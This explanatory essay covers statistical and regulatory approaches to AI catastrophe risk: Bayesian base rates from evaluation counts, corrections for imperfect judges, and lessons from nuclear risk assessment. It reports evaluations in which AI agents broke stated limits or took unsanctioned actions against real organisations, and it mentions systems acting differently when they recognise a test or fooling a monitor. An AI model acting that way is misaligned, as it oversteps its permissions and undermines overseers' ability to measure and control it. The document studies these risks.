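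The post is right about cheap measures. Incident reporting and testing are justified at both probabilities under modest assumptions, and so is raising research spending from a very low level if early projects are at all productive. The post is also right about a permanent moratorium under most of the economic assumptions above, because the value of longer lives or the degree of risk aversion affects the result far more than the difference between 0.38% and 3%.

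The reply is right about the size of research budgets, a one-year slowdown, and withholding a release when the benefit is moderate. In Growiec and Prettner's calculation with logarithmic utility, people facing a 10% risk of immediate extinction would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year to eliminate it. At the same growth and discount rates, their formula gives 46% for a risk of 3% and about 8% for 0.38%. Both of these sacrifices are enormous, but they differ enough that any finance ministry would budget for them differently.

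A small change in probability can also reverse a decision. In Jones's simplest model, with logarithmic utility, each year of using AI adds 10% to consumption and carries a constant risk of extinction. If the annual risk is 1%, the best policy is to use AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer and has a one-in-three chance of killing everyone. If it is 2%, the best policy is to stop at once. The switch happens at about 1.7% a year, because a year of life is worth six years of consumption. Near that threshold, an estimate accurate only to within an order of magnitude can't settle the decision.

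### Measures that do little or backfire

A high probability of catastrophe does not justify a measure that fails to reduce it. The test multiplies p by the measure's effectiveness, r, so an eightfold disagreement about r matters exactly as much as the eightfold gap between superforecasters' and AI experts' estimates of p. Commenters on the forum post suggested estimating separately how likely people are to survive if they do nothing and how much sustained effort can change those odds. Most published figures are not clear estimates of either.

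Jones's cut-offs assume that a moratorium removes the whole risk. If some developers ignore it and it removes only half the risk, while all the extra growth is still lost, the three cut-offs that divided the groups rise from 0.9%, 1.9% and 2.6% to about 1.8%, 3.7% and 5%. Both groups should then reject the moratorium in two of the three cases.

A measure can also increase the risk it is meant to reduce. Suppose a national pause hands the lead to a less careful developer abroad and raises the risk of extinction by a tenth of its current level. If a life is valued at $10 million, the harm to each American is equivalent to $3,800 at the superforecasters' figure and $30,000 at the experts', before counting any lost growth. The more dangerous someone thinks AI is, the more strongly they should oppose a pause that they expect to backfire. Two people who both put the risk at 20% can therefore reasonably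 vote differently on a pause if they disagree about whether it would backfire.

Advocates sometimes state a measure's effect in percentage points, which hides the dependence on the prior. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers discusses a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. He writes that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation (Gowers, 2026). That figure is the same whatever the starting probability, but the starting probability affects how plausible the reduction is. A cut of 0.1 percentage points removes a thirtieth of the risk if the risk is 3%, and more than a quarter if it is 0.38%.

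The institute's founder, Jacob Tsimerman, admits that an international treaty to slow AI would probably do far more for safety than better mathematical theory, especially in the short term. A treaty would also cost vastly more. If the probability of danger is 3%, a one-year slowdown must remove 6% of the danger to be worthwhile, whereas an institute that cost each American ten cents would have to remove only about 0.00003%. Someone who doubts that mathematics can help much could still support the institute and reject the treaty.

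## Estimating how often AI systems are dangerous from those already tested

When evaluators can count how many tested systems behaved dangerously, for example by breaking their instructions, a decision-maker can estimate the prior from those counts instead of choosing it from published forecasts. This is not possible for extinction, because AI has never caused one. The estimate is a base rate, the share of a defined class of AI systems that is dangerous in a defined sense. It applies to the next system in the class and does not forecast what AI will do this century.

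### What the existing counts measure

"Dangerous" can mean that a system has a dangerous capability, that it tends to take unauthorised actions, or that it has caused harm. Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeBench*, measured the first two separately. They gave eight models 30 security-testing tasks, once with no restrictions and once with a written limit on what the model was allowed to touch, which made the goal impossible to reach without breaking the limit. Unrestricted, the models reached the goal in 12.2% to 81.1% of runs. When given the limit, they broke it in an estimated 13% to 66% of runs, with 180 runs per model. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 was 10 percentage points more capable than its Sonnet 4.6, yet it kept to the limit 35.6 points more often. Counting capable systems is therefore a poor way to estimate how many tend to take unauthorised actions.

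The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 10 runs in which an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35. The other five models did not do so in any of their 44 runs combined. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused real-world harm.

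| Source | What counts as dangerous | Runs | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caldwell and colleagues | Breaking a stated limit when the goal requires it | 13% to 66% of each model's 180 | 8 of 8 |
| AISI | Unsanctioned action against real people or organisations | 10 of 122 (8.2%) | 2 of 7 |
| AISI | Real-world harm | 0 of 122 | 0 of 7 |

The rate per run, 8.2%, is an average over seven models that behaved very differently, so it is a poor guide to any one of them. The share of models with an event, 2 of 7, depends on how many times the evaluators ran each model. The five models without an event had about nine runs each, and a model with a true rate of 8.2% would have a 46% chance of no events in nine runs. The share is also uncertain because only seven models were tested, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 4% to 71%.

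A system that rarely causes a dangerous event in any one run can still be dangerous if people use it heavily. If the rate is 0.1% per run, the chance of at least one such event in 1,000 runs is 63%.

Counts from different tests can't simply be added together. Anthropic's review of 141,000 past evaluation runs found three incidents, a rate nearly 4,000 times lower than AISI's. But Anthropic was looking for break-ins across a wide variety of tests, while AISI counted a broader set of actions in one difficult exercise.

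### Borrowing information from other systems

Empirical Bayes is a method for estimating the prior itself from data on many similar cases. The statistician Herbert Robbins set it out in 1956. Robbins, in *An Empirical Bayes Approach to Statistics*, considered an estimation problem that occurs repeatedly, where each case has its own unknown rate and all the rates come from one unknown distribution. He showed that the earlier cases reveal enough about that distribution to improve the estimate for the next one. For counts of random events, his estimate for a case with x events is:

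(x + 1) × (number of cases with x + 1 events)/(number of cases with x events)

At one European car insurer, 7,840 policyholders made no claim in a year and 1,317 made one. For a driver who made no claim, the formula gives an expected number of claims in a similar year of 1,317/7,840, or 0.17, whereas an estimate based only on that driver's record would be zero.

Robbins's formula needs thousands of cases. With only a few AI systems, analysts usually assume that the underlying rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. Reactor-safety analysts use a related method called two-stage Bayes. The steps are:

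1. Record the number of runs and violations for each system already tested.
2. Fit a and b to those counts. The average rate is a/(a + b). The sum a + b is larger when the systems are more alike.
3. Use the fitted distribution as the prior for the next system.
4. After r violations in n runs of that system, estimate its rate as (a + r)/(a + b + n).

The prior therefore has the same weight as a + b extra runs. *DIAG* (2026), a paper on generating training data for mathematics, uses the same formula so that small samples don't lead to wrong conclusions about which topics are useful.

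Suppose evaluators have tested ten systems 50 times each and counted 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 6 and 10 violations. The average rate is 6%. The variance of the ten rates is about 3.4 times what chance would produce if every system had a 6% rate. This excess implies a beta prior with a + b of about 20, so a is 1.2 and b is 18.8. An eleventh system then commits 4 violations in 20 runs, a rate of 20%. Its estimated rate is 5.2/40, or 13%, halfway between its own rate and the group's average. If it had committed 40 violations in 200 runs, the estimate would be 18.7%, because its own record would far outweigh the prior.

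To use the fitted distribution to decide whether to restrict a system, the decision-maker must say which violation rates are dangerous. If a system is dangerous when it commits violations in more than 10% of runs, about 18% of systems are dangerous under the fitted distribution, so the prior for the untested eleventh system is 18%. Four violations in 20 runs raise that probability to about 69%, and 20 clean runs lower it to about 2.5%. At k = 10, the break-even probability is 9.1%, so the decision-maker would restrict the untested system but let it proceed after 20 clean runs.

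Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, tested this kind of adjustment on 18 baseball players. They used each player's first 45 at-bats to predict his batting average for the rest of the season. Moving each player's early average about four-fifths of the way to the group's average, on a transformed scale, cut the total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01 and improved the prediction for 15 of the 18 players.

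Roberto Clemente was one of the three exceptions. He was hitting .400, the method lowered his estimate to .290, and he finished at .346. His earlier seasons had already shown that he was exceptional, but the method did not use them. A version that limited how far any estimate could move put him at .351, though it cut the total error by a factor of 3.0 instead of 3.5. Such a limit is worth having in safety work, where a dangerous system could otherwise look acceptable because most systems in its group are safe.

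Pulling estimates toward the average can also change their order. If the models in AISI's exercise varied as much as those in the invented example, with a + b again equal to 20, Mythos 5's rate would fall from 21% to 17% and GPT-5.6 Sol's would rise from 2.9% to 4.8%. A model with no events in nine runs would get 5.7%, higher than Sol, because nine runs without an event are only weak evidence of a low rate. Efron and Morris saw the same effect in rates of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest raw rate dropped to twelfth because its rate was measured so imprecisely.

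### When no tested system was dangerous

Suppose evaluators have tested 200 systems and found none dangerous. The true share of dangerous systems is probably low, but it may not be zero. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends that when an event has not happened in n cases, surgeons take about 3/n as the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval. For 200 systems, that limit is 1.5%. If the true share were higher, the chance of finding no dangerous systems among 200 would be less than 5%.

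A Bayesian estimate updates a beta prior with the test results and takes the mean of the resulting distribution. If 200 systems have been tested and none was dangerous, the uniform prior (a = b = 1), which treats every share of dangerous systems from 0% to 100% as equally likely, gives 1/202. The Jeffreys prior (a = b = 0.5), another common choice for someone who claims no prior knowledge, gives 0.5/201. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, propose 2/(5n), where n is the number of systems tested, which keeps the largest expected error small.

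| Method | Estimated share of dangerous systems | Restrict the next untested system if k is above |
|---|---|---|
| 95% upper bound | 1.5% | 66 |
| Uniform prior | 0.50% | 201 |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.25% | 401 |
| 2/(5n) | 0.20% | 499 |

The two supposedly neutral priors give estimates that differ by a factor of two, so at k = 300 they lead to opposite actions. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (2002), show that smaller values of a = b push the estimate arbitrarily close to zero. They add that priors with a = b are unrealistic for rare events, since they put half their probability on rates above 50%. If earlier, similar systems exist, a prior fitted to them avoids both problems.

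The decision rule should use the average rather than the upper bound, because expected loss depends on the average. Using a cautious value for one input can also make a danger look smaller. Winkler and colleagues give the case of Smith's newborn daughter, the first baby to test positive for a rare disorder after about 13,000 negative results. Using the 3/n upper bound for the false-positive rate gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, while using the average from a prior based on medical advice gave 5.3%. Likewise, an evaluator who uses the upper bound for a safety test's false-alarm rate will underestimate the danger of a system that the test flags.

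If the 200 systems were independent and similar to the next one, the result would remove most of the disputed range. Testing would find 200 safe systems in a row only 0.2% of the time if 3% of systems were dangerous, and less than once in a billion times if 10% were. An upper limit of 1.5% shrinks the range of priors from 0.38%–50% to 0.38%–1.5%, and narrows the disputed band from a factor of 262 to a factor of 4. The bottom of the range doesn't move, because a clean record is consistent with both 0.38% and 0.01%. Reducing the upper limit to 0.38% would take about 790 safe systems.

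Evaluators have far fewer than 200 comparable advanced systems. With seven safe systems, about the number in AISI's exercise, the 95% upper bound on the rate of dangerous systems is 35%, and the uniform and Jeffreys priors give estimates of 11% and 6%.

### Correcting for how the data arose

These calculations assume that the tested systems are a random sample from the class the next system belongs to, and that the test results are correct. Neither assumption is true of AI, and every correction for them widens the range of the estimate.

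The next system will probably be more capable than most of those in the data. An analyst can let the average rate of danger vary with capability or release date, which makes the prior less certain the further the new system is from the old ones. Without this adjustment, the estimate is overconfident. For example, *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) forecasts hard-drive failures with empirical Bayes, and its intervals were far too narrow when the model omitted year-to-year changes.

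A simpler fix is to give old results less weight. *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (2026) uses millions of public test responses to set the average of its prior, but keeps a + b at 2, so a few new results outweigh the prior. If 200 safe older systems count as only 20 newer ones, the upper bound rises from 1.5% to 14%.

Developers often build several systems from one base model, and these are likely to share flaws. If the 200 systems are 20 families of ten, with a correlation of 0.5 within each family, they provide only about as much information as 36 independent systems, and the upper bound on the share that are dangerous is about 8%. The usual solution is a hierarchical model, which estimates how much families differ from each other and how much systems within a family differ. Kauk used a model with grouped effects of this kind to analyse the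 241 language models' estimates of existential risk. Runs can be related too. In AISI's exercise, most of the unsanctioned actions came from one agent's sustained activity, so the 10 runs aren't 10 independent warnings.

**Selective testing.** Evaluators may test a system thoroughly only if it already worries them. Suppose there are 100 highly capable systems and 900 less capable ones. Evaluators test 90 of the highly capable systems and find 9 dangerous, then test 45 of the others and find none. The raw share is 9 of 135, or 6.7%. Dividing each result by the system's chance of being tested gives the correct share for all 1,000 systems, 1%. This weighting makes the estimate less precise, so the 135 tests give only about as much precision as 55 equally weighted ones.

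The weights also have to match the systems the decision covers. A regulator considering another highly capable system needs the 10% rate for that group. Weighting can't provide a rate for a type of system that nobody has tested.

**Wrong test results.** A test's specificity is one minus its false-positive rate. Together with its sensitivity, it determines the share of systems that the test flags:

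flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, named after the two researchers who published it in 1978:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a test with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 20 of 200 systems as dangerous, the estimated share of dangerous systems, corrected for the test's errors, is 0.05/0.85, or 5.9%, instead of 10%. The correction raises the standard error from 2.1 to 2.5 percentage points, even if the test's accuracy is known exactly.

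Correcting a prevalence estimate for a test's errors can lose much more precision when the test's error rates are themselves estimates, as they are in practice. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, corrected a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants tested positive for HIV. The estimated prevalence fell from 5.3% to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty arose because the study that measured the test's specificity included only 32 uninfected people.

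The formula can also give impossible answers. If the test in the example flagged 8 of 200 systems, fewer than its false alarms alone should produce, the corrected share would be −1.2%. *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020) lists frequent negative estimates among the method's main flaws. A Bayesian version keeps the answer between 0% and 100% and includes the uncertainty about the test, but it can't make up for weak data. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) applied one to a Covid-19 survey in California that found 1.5% positive with a false-positive rate of about 0.5%. The resulting probability distribution had a second peak at zero, so the survey was partly compatible with almost no infections.

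AI evaluators often use another AI model to judge test runs, and a weak judge makes the correction for its errors unstable. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), intervals can widen sharply when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1. With 20% sensitivity and 98% specificity, the correction multiplies any error in the flagged share by 5.6. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that caught roughly a fifth of the known failure patterns in AI agents that handle transactions. It argues that a reported failure rate of 0% from such a judge puts no limit on the true rate unless people check independently. If people confirmed that a test catches a fifth of dangerous systems, finding no flags among 200 systems would give an upper bound of 7.5% on the share that are dangerous, instead of the 1.5% for a test that catches them all.

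ScopeBench has better evidence for its judge. In an audit of 36 violations, the judge missed none, although it sometimes flagged runs that were within the limit. By the 3/n rule, it could still be missing up to about 8% of violations.

Incident databases are a weaker basis for estimating how often AI systems are dangerous. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* corrects counts of reported AI incidents for classification errors. For 16 of its 20 risk categories, nobody had measured what share of the incidents in one source the classifier found, so the analysis uses an assumed share of about 1%. Each correctly identified incident therefore counts as about a hundred, and the estimate depends largely on the assumption.

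Systems may act differently in real use than in tests, so test rates could be too high or too low. Caldwell and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound because real tasks usually offer a permitted route to the goal. AISI switched off the developers' safety filters and allowed internet access, and it does not know whether the agents thought their targets were real. But test rates would be too low for systems that can recognise a test.

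To estimate the rate in real use, an analyst can multiply the test rate by an unknown factor and give that factor a probability distribution. If the factor could be anything from 0.1 to 10, AISI's 8.2% becomes a range from 0.8% to 82%, which is wider, measured in odds, than the range from 0.38% to 50%. More tests of the same kind wouldn't narrow the first range. To do that, developers would have to monitor systems in real use and compare the rate there with the test rate.

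The corrections for related systems and for dangerous systems that the test misses also compound. If the 200 systems tested come from 20 families of ten, and the test catches a fifth of dangerous systems, finding none gives an upper bound of about 40% on the share that are dangerous. This rules out very little of a range that ends at 50%.

### From test counts to a worldwide catastrophe

Counts are most useful for priors about behaviour that evaluators see often. Someone who gives a 1% probability that the next model will break a stated limit in a test like ScopeBench has to explain why all eight models did. Similarly, anyone certain that every advanced model would attack outsiders in AISI's exercise has to explain the 44 runs without such an attack, although there were too few runs per model to rule out a moderate rate.

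No AI system has caused a worldwide catastrophe, but that record will remain weak evidence of safety for a long time. If developers had made 200 releases without a catastrophe, the upper bound on the risk would be 1.5% per release. Even a 50% forecast for the century, spread over 100 independent releases, implies only 0.7% per release, so 200 safe releases would not rule it out. Ruling out 0.7% would take about 430 safe releases, and ruling out the 0.03% implied by a 3% forecast would take nearly 10,000. Those releases would also have to be as dangerous as future ones, which forecasters dispute. For extinction, the recorded count would be zero whatever the risk, because nobody would survive to record one.

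Test counts constrain the probability that a system has a dangerous tendency, but not the probability that this tendency leads to a catastrophe. Suppose two forecasters accept that 30% of advanced systems would take unauthorised actions. One thinks that one in 100 such systems would cause a catastrophe, and the other thinks one in 100,000. Their priors that the next system will cause a catastrophe are then 0.3% and 0.0003%, and measuring the 30% more precisely would not narrow this 1,000-fold difference.

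## How nuclear regulators act on disputed accident frequencies

Nuclear regulators have faced a similar problem for half a century. Power cuts and small leaks at reactors are common enough for regulators to measure how often they happen. The worst accidents have happened a handful of times or never, and experts' estimates of their frequency can differ by factors of a thousand. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) still has to make licensing decisions, and one of its main tools is probabilistic risk assessment. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) describes it as an engineering analysis of what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences would be.

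### From a disturbance to a damaged core

The analysis starts from initiating events, which are disturbances to normal operation such as a burst pipe, a fire or an earthquake. Each has a frequency, its average number of occurrences per year. An event tree follows what could happen next, branching wherever a safety system could work or fail. Suppose a plant loses its outside power supply 0.05 times a year. The backup generators fail in 1 of every 1,000 such losses, and operators fail to restore power soon enough in 1 of every 10 of those cases. This path leads to reactor core damage 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.1 times a year, or 5 times in a million years.

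The core damage frequency is the sum of the frequencies of all such paths, possibly thousands of them. Core damage means fuel damage severe enough that the radioactive material, if it escaped, could significantly affect public health. A second measure, the large early release frequency, counts only accidents in which a lot of radioactive material escapes before emergency measures can protect people nearby.

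The initiating-event frequency corresponds to the prior, because it describes the danger before anyone takes the plant's defences into account. Analysts multiply it by the probabilities of the later failures on an accident path, so a tenfold disagreement about it changes that path's contribution to the total tenfold.

For common events, analysts start with an estimate based on data from many plants and update it with the record of the plant they are assessing. Two-stage Bayes, which the risk analyst Stan Kaplan set out in 1983, allows for differences between plants. Like empirical Bayes, it uses other plants' records to form a prior for the plant being assessed. Empirical Bayes fits a single distribution to those records, while Kaplan's method keeps many possible distributions and weights each by how well it explains the records.

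Suppose plants lose outside power 0.05 times a year on average, and one plant has lost it 3 times in 20 years, or 0.15 times a year. If plants differ so much that the average should count only as much as 5 years of the plant's own data, the estimate for this plant is 0.13 times a year. If plants are so alike that the average should count as much as 80 years of data, the estimate is 0.07. Two-stage Bayes gives an estimate between these two.

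These methods have little data to use when no plant has ever had the event. American plants had no large early release in about 3,840 reactor-years. Siu and colleagues estimate an average frequency of about 2 per 100,000 reactor-years, but their 5th and 95th percentiles differ by a factor of 50,000. The Jeffreys prior used earlier would give 0.5/3,840, or 13 per 100,000, more than six times as high. Siu and colleagues warn that the analyst's prior heavily influences any such estimate.

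Dividing the world's reactor accidents by its reactor-years gives a frequency that depends on what counts as an accident. One author counted 11 core damage events and got 8 per 10,000 reactor-years. Another counted three, treating the three damaged reactors at Fukushima in 2011 as one accident, and got 2 per 10,000. Assessments of individual American plants give 0.04 to 1 per 10,000, with an average of about 0.5. Siu and colleagues prefer the assessments, because worldwide counts don't account for differences between reactors or for safety improvements over time.

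The American record is compatible with the assessments. At a rate of 5 core damage accidents per 100,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one in 3,840 reactor-years was 17%, and one occurred, at Three Mile Island in 1979. The worldwide record fits less well. At the same rate, the probability of four or more separate accidents in 15,400 reactor-years would be below 1%, and one published list includes four, counting Fukushima once. Either the reactors in the worldwide record were more dangerous than today's American ones or the assessments are too optimistic, and the number of accidents isn't enough to tell which.

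### How often large pipes break

American nuclear plants must have emergency cooling that can cope with a sudden, complete break of the largest pipe carrying coolant, although engineers consider such a break extremely unlikely. In the 2000s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considered basing this requirement on how often breaks of each size were expected to occur, so it needed to estimate frequencies for breaks that had never happened.

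The first big American assessment of reactor risk, the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, had fewer than 200 reactor-years of experience to draw on. According to the NRC, the study took its pipe-break frequencies mostly from oil and gas pipelines, adjusted for length. The NRC's *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* (2008) describes a later estimate based on the judgment of 12 specialists.

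The panel first agreed how to break the problem into parts, such as pipe systems, materials and kinds of corrosion. Some members calculated frequencies for a few well-defined reference cases. Each member then estimated how much more or less frequent other failures were than the reference cases, giving a middle value and upper and lower bounds. Members had to explain their reasons in a day-long interview. Afterwards they saw the group's preliminary results and could revise their answers. Because experts tend to be overconfident, the analysts widened the ranges of the members who had given the narrowest ones.

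The table gives the results for pressurized-water reactors, the most common type, in breaks per million years of operating one reactor.

| Break at least this wide | Median | Mean | 95th percentile divided by 5th |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 inches | 3,900 | 7,300 | 33 |
| 3 inches | 3.4 | 16 | 290 |
| 7 inches | 0.31 | 1.6 | 440 |
| 14 inches | 0.012 | 0.20 | 1,400 |
| 31 inches | 0.0012 | 0.029 | 2,300 |

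The estimates become more uncertain as they move away from the data. Only the smallest breaks had ever occurred, and the panel's mean frequency for those was about twice the rate in the operating record. Part of the difference was deliberate, because the specialists expected a form of corrosion to cause more failures in small components as plants aged.

The last column shows the uncertainty within the specialists' own estimates. They also disagreed with one another by several orders of magnitude, and the 95% confidence interval for the group's figure spanned up to a factor of 1,000. The AI priors used here range from 0.38% to 50%, a factor of 262 in odds. The specialists mostly agreed on which pipes were vulnerable and why, so people can agree about how a disaster would happen and still disagree about its probability.

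How the analysts combined the specialists' answers affected the results more than any other choice they tested. If one specialist says 1 in a million and another says 1 in a billion, the geometric mean is about 1 in 32 million and the arithmetic mean is about 1 in 2 million, 16 times as high. The published table uses geometric means, which came close to the panel's medians. The earlier expected-cost argument for the arithmetic mean also applies to accident frequencies.

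The study did not settle the dispute, and the NRC declined to recommend one set of frequencies for every purpose. When its staff chose break sizes for a proposed new rule, they considered the results of all the methods, not just those in the main table.

### Earthquakes in the eastern United States

A dispute about earthquakes led regulators to change how they collect expert opinion. An earthquake severely damaged Charleston, South Carolina, in 1886, and the US Geological Survey later advised the NRC that a similar one could strike elsewhere along the eastern seaboard. According to National Academies reviewers, this advice prompted two studies of the hazard at nuclear plants east of the Rocky Mountains. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory did one, and the industry-funded Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) did the other.

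The studies ranked the sites in roughly the same order of danger, but NRC reports that their mean hazard estimates differed significantly, as did the answers of individual experts within each study. The studies shared some experts and used broadly similar inputs. They differed mainly in how they represented uncertainty about which earthquake model was right.

As with the AI forecasts, a few extreme answers can raise the mean greatly while barely moving the median. Savy, at Livermore, estimated the hazard for a physics laboratory in Princeton and recommended using the median for design, which would give such answers almost no influence.

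In Savy's figures, shaking of at least 0.06 g (6% of the acceleration of gravity) had a yearly chance of 2 in 1,000, and shaking of at least 0.19 g had a yearly chance of 2 in 10,000. Here, a tenfold difference in frequency corresponds to about a threefold difference in the shaking to design for. An engineer can cover part of a disagreement about frequency by building something stronger, but that isn't possible when the only choice is to restrict or proceed.

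The NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI then sponsored a seven-member Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, or SSHAC. Its most important conclusion was that hazard studies disagreed more because of differences in procedure than because of technical differences. Under its 1997 guidance, a study should represent the range of interpretations that the informed technical community would hold after considering the same data. Experts must therefore evaluate everyone's models instead of arguing for their own, and named people take responsibility for the final distribution. The guidance sets out four levels of study, and the higher levels cost more and use more complex procedures.

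The committee's procedure requires experts to agree on a fair description of their disagreement rather than on a frequency. This is much like agreeing on a credal set, although the committee also wanted weights on the alternatives. The procedure became widely used, even though a National Academies panel had reservations about the committee's treatment of uncertainty. Between 2008 and 2011, a joint project used the procedure's second-highest level of study to build a regional earthquake model meant to include the technical community's diverse interpretations, according to PreventionWeb's *Central and Eastern United States seismic source characterization for nuclear facilities*. The committee's three former sponsors published the model together.

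### What the regulator does with the numbers

Plant owners often ask to change their licence conditions, for example to test a component less often. NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174 gives guidelines for the resulting increase in the yearly core damage frequency:

- Below 1 in a million, the NRC will consider the change without requiring a calculation of the plant's total.
- Between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000, it will consider the change only if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000.
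- Above 1 in 100,000, it will not normally consider the change.

The guidelines for large early releases are ten times stricter. The NRC deliberately leaves the boundaries imprecise and scrutinizes an application more closely as its figures approach them.

Owners compare mean values with these guidelines. Siu and colleagues give the example of a plant whose core damage frequency has a 5th percentile of 1 in a million and a 95th percentile of 1 in 10,000. The median is 1 in 100,000, but the mean is 2.7 times as high because the distribution has a long upper tail. Using the mean is therefore somewhat more cautious than using the median, and the difference grows with the uncertainty.

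Estimates of the increase are also more reliable than estimates of the total. The owner runs the same model with and without the change, so errors in parts of the model that the change doesn't affect cancel out.

The owner must then test whether the result holds under reasonable alternatives to the disputed assumptions. The guide defines a reasonable alternative as one that the technical community broadly accepts and that has at least as sound a basis as the original assumption. The result should generally stay within the guidelines under these alternatives. Where it doesn't, the analysis may suggest extra safeguards or monitoring. The owner can also redesign the change to avoid affecting the part of the plant where the risk is most uncertain.

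A strict version of this test for AI would let a system proceed only if every credible prior favored proceeding. With priors from 0.38% to 50% and k = 10, the evidence would need a likelihood ratio below 0.1. Minimax regret set the cut-off at 0.51 in the earlier example, so the nuclear approach puts more of the burden on the applicant. The nuclear approach would also exclude priors without a sound technical basis, possibly including most published estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe.

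Even a change that meets all the numerical guidelines must preserve defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection. A plant should withstand disturbances, prevent core damage if a disturbance occurs, contain the radioactive material if the core is damaged, and protect the public if material escapes. The NRC values these layers partly because they guard against unforeseen failures that no model includes. It also prefers engineered equipment to procedures that people must follow.

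The accident at Three Mile Island badly damaged the core, but the containment building limited the release of radioactive iodine to about 0.55 terabecquerels. Chernobyl, whose reactor had no comparable building, released about 1.2 million terabecquerels. Containment protected people near Three Mile Island without relying on a correct estimate of how likely an accident was.

### Criticism and accidents

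In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that it could not tell whether the Reactor Safety Study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it did not consider the overall risk estimate reliable.

Two months later a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. Coolant drained out, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling. The Reactor Safety Study had stressed human error and pointed out that small leaks could contribute more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that regulators worried about. Its description of what could go wrong was therefore valuable even though its overall probability estimate was unreliable. The 2008 pipe study excluded stuck valves, so analysts have to add their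 frequency separately.

At Fukushima, the dispute was about the frequency of tsunamis. In 2002 a Japanese government panel estimated a 20% chance of a tsunami-generating earthquake of about magnitude 8 somewhere along the Japan Trench within 30 years. In 2008 the plant's owner, TEPCO, calculated from the panel's work that waves could reach 15.7 metres at the site, whose defences were designed for about 6 metres. TEPCO asked for further study and had not built higher defences when waves of 14 to 15 metres arrived in March 2011.

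TEPCO had reason to take the danger seriously even if it doubted the panel. The panel's estimate of a 20% chance of an earthquake in 30 years is about 0.7% a year. If only one such earthquake in ten would threaten the plant, and the panel had only a one-in-seven chance of being right, the yearly chance of a dangerous wave would still be about 1 in 10,000. The NRC's guidelines call for reducing risk when total core damage frequency is above that level. By waiting for the experts to agree, TEPCO in effect used a probability much lower than 1 in 10,000.

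The waves also disabled several defences at once by flooding the site's electrical equipment and backup generators. When one event can disable every generator, multiplying their individual failure probabilities underestimates the chance of losing them all. American assessments had already identified long power losses as a serious danger, and since 1988 the NRC had required plants to withstand them for a set period. But Siu and colleagues acknowledge that methods for assessing some external hazards, including tsunamis, were less mature than those for failures inside a plant.

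Critics complained that risk assessments had not predicted the Fukushima accident. Siu and colleagues reply that assessments list possible accidents and their likelihoods, but don't predict which will happen. That reply is fair for a single accident, but it makes the likelihoods hard to refute, because an assessment can be badly wrong about a rare event for decades before the accident record shows it.

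### What carries over to AI

Spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, the superforecasters' 0.38% probability of human extinction from AI is about 5 in 100,000 a year, and the AI experts' 3% is about 39 in 100,000. The NRC would not normally consider a licence change that added more than 1 in 100,000 a year to one reactor's core damage frequency, and core damage is a far smaller disaster than extinction. If society applied that limit to AI, the eightfold gap between the groups would make no difference, because both figures exceed it. However, the benefits of AI could be far larger than those of a licence change, which would justify a higher limit.

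Several parts of the nuclear approach would work for AI without agreement on a prior. A developer could estimate how much a proposed change, such as giving a model internet access, would add to the risk, instead of estimating the total risk. It could check whether its conclusion still holds under other experts' assumptions. It could also limit what a system can reach, keep people able to shut it down and prepare for an escape. To protect against unforeseen failures, these safeguards must not share a weakness, such as reliance on one monitoring model that the system can fool.

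Warning signs could help too. Many of the pipe specialists considered cracks and leaks a good guide to where larger breaks would happen, and an NRC programme ranks events at plants by how close they came to core damage. Analysts can rank events this way because they have models of how a failed component leads to core damage. AI developers could rank incidents such as the 2026 break-ins similarly, but there is no comparable model of how a break-in by an AI system would lead to a worldwide catastrophe.

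People setting danger thresholds for AI lack other advantages that nuclear regulators have. American reactors have operated for thousands of reactor-years, and pumps and valves fail often enough for analysts to measure their failure rates. Plants also change slowly, so the pipe specialists could assume that reactors would keep operating much as they had before. A new AI system, by contrast, may have abilities that no earlier one had.

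An AI system, unlike a pipe, may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Published core damage frequencies for nuclear plants typically exclude deliberate attacks, so they don't account for an intelligent opponent.

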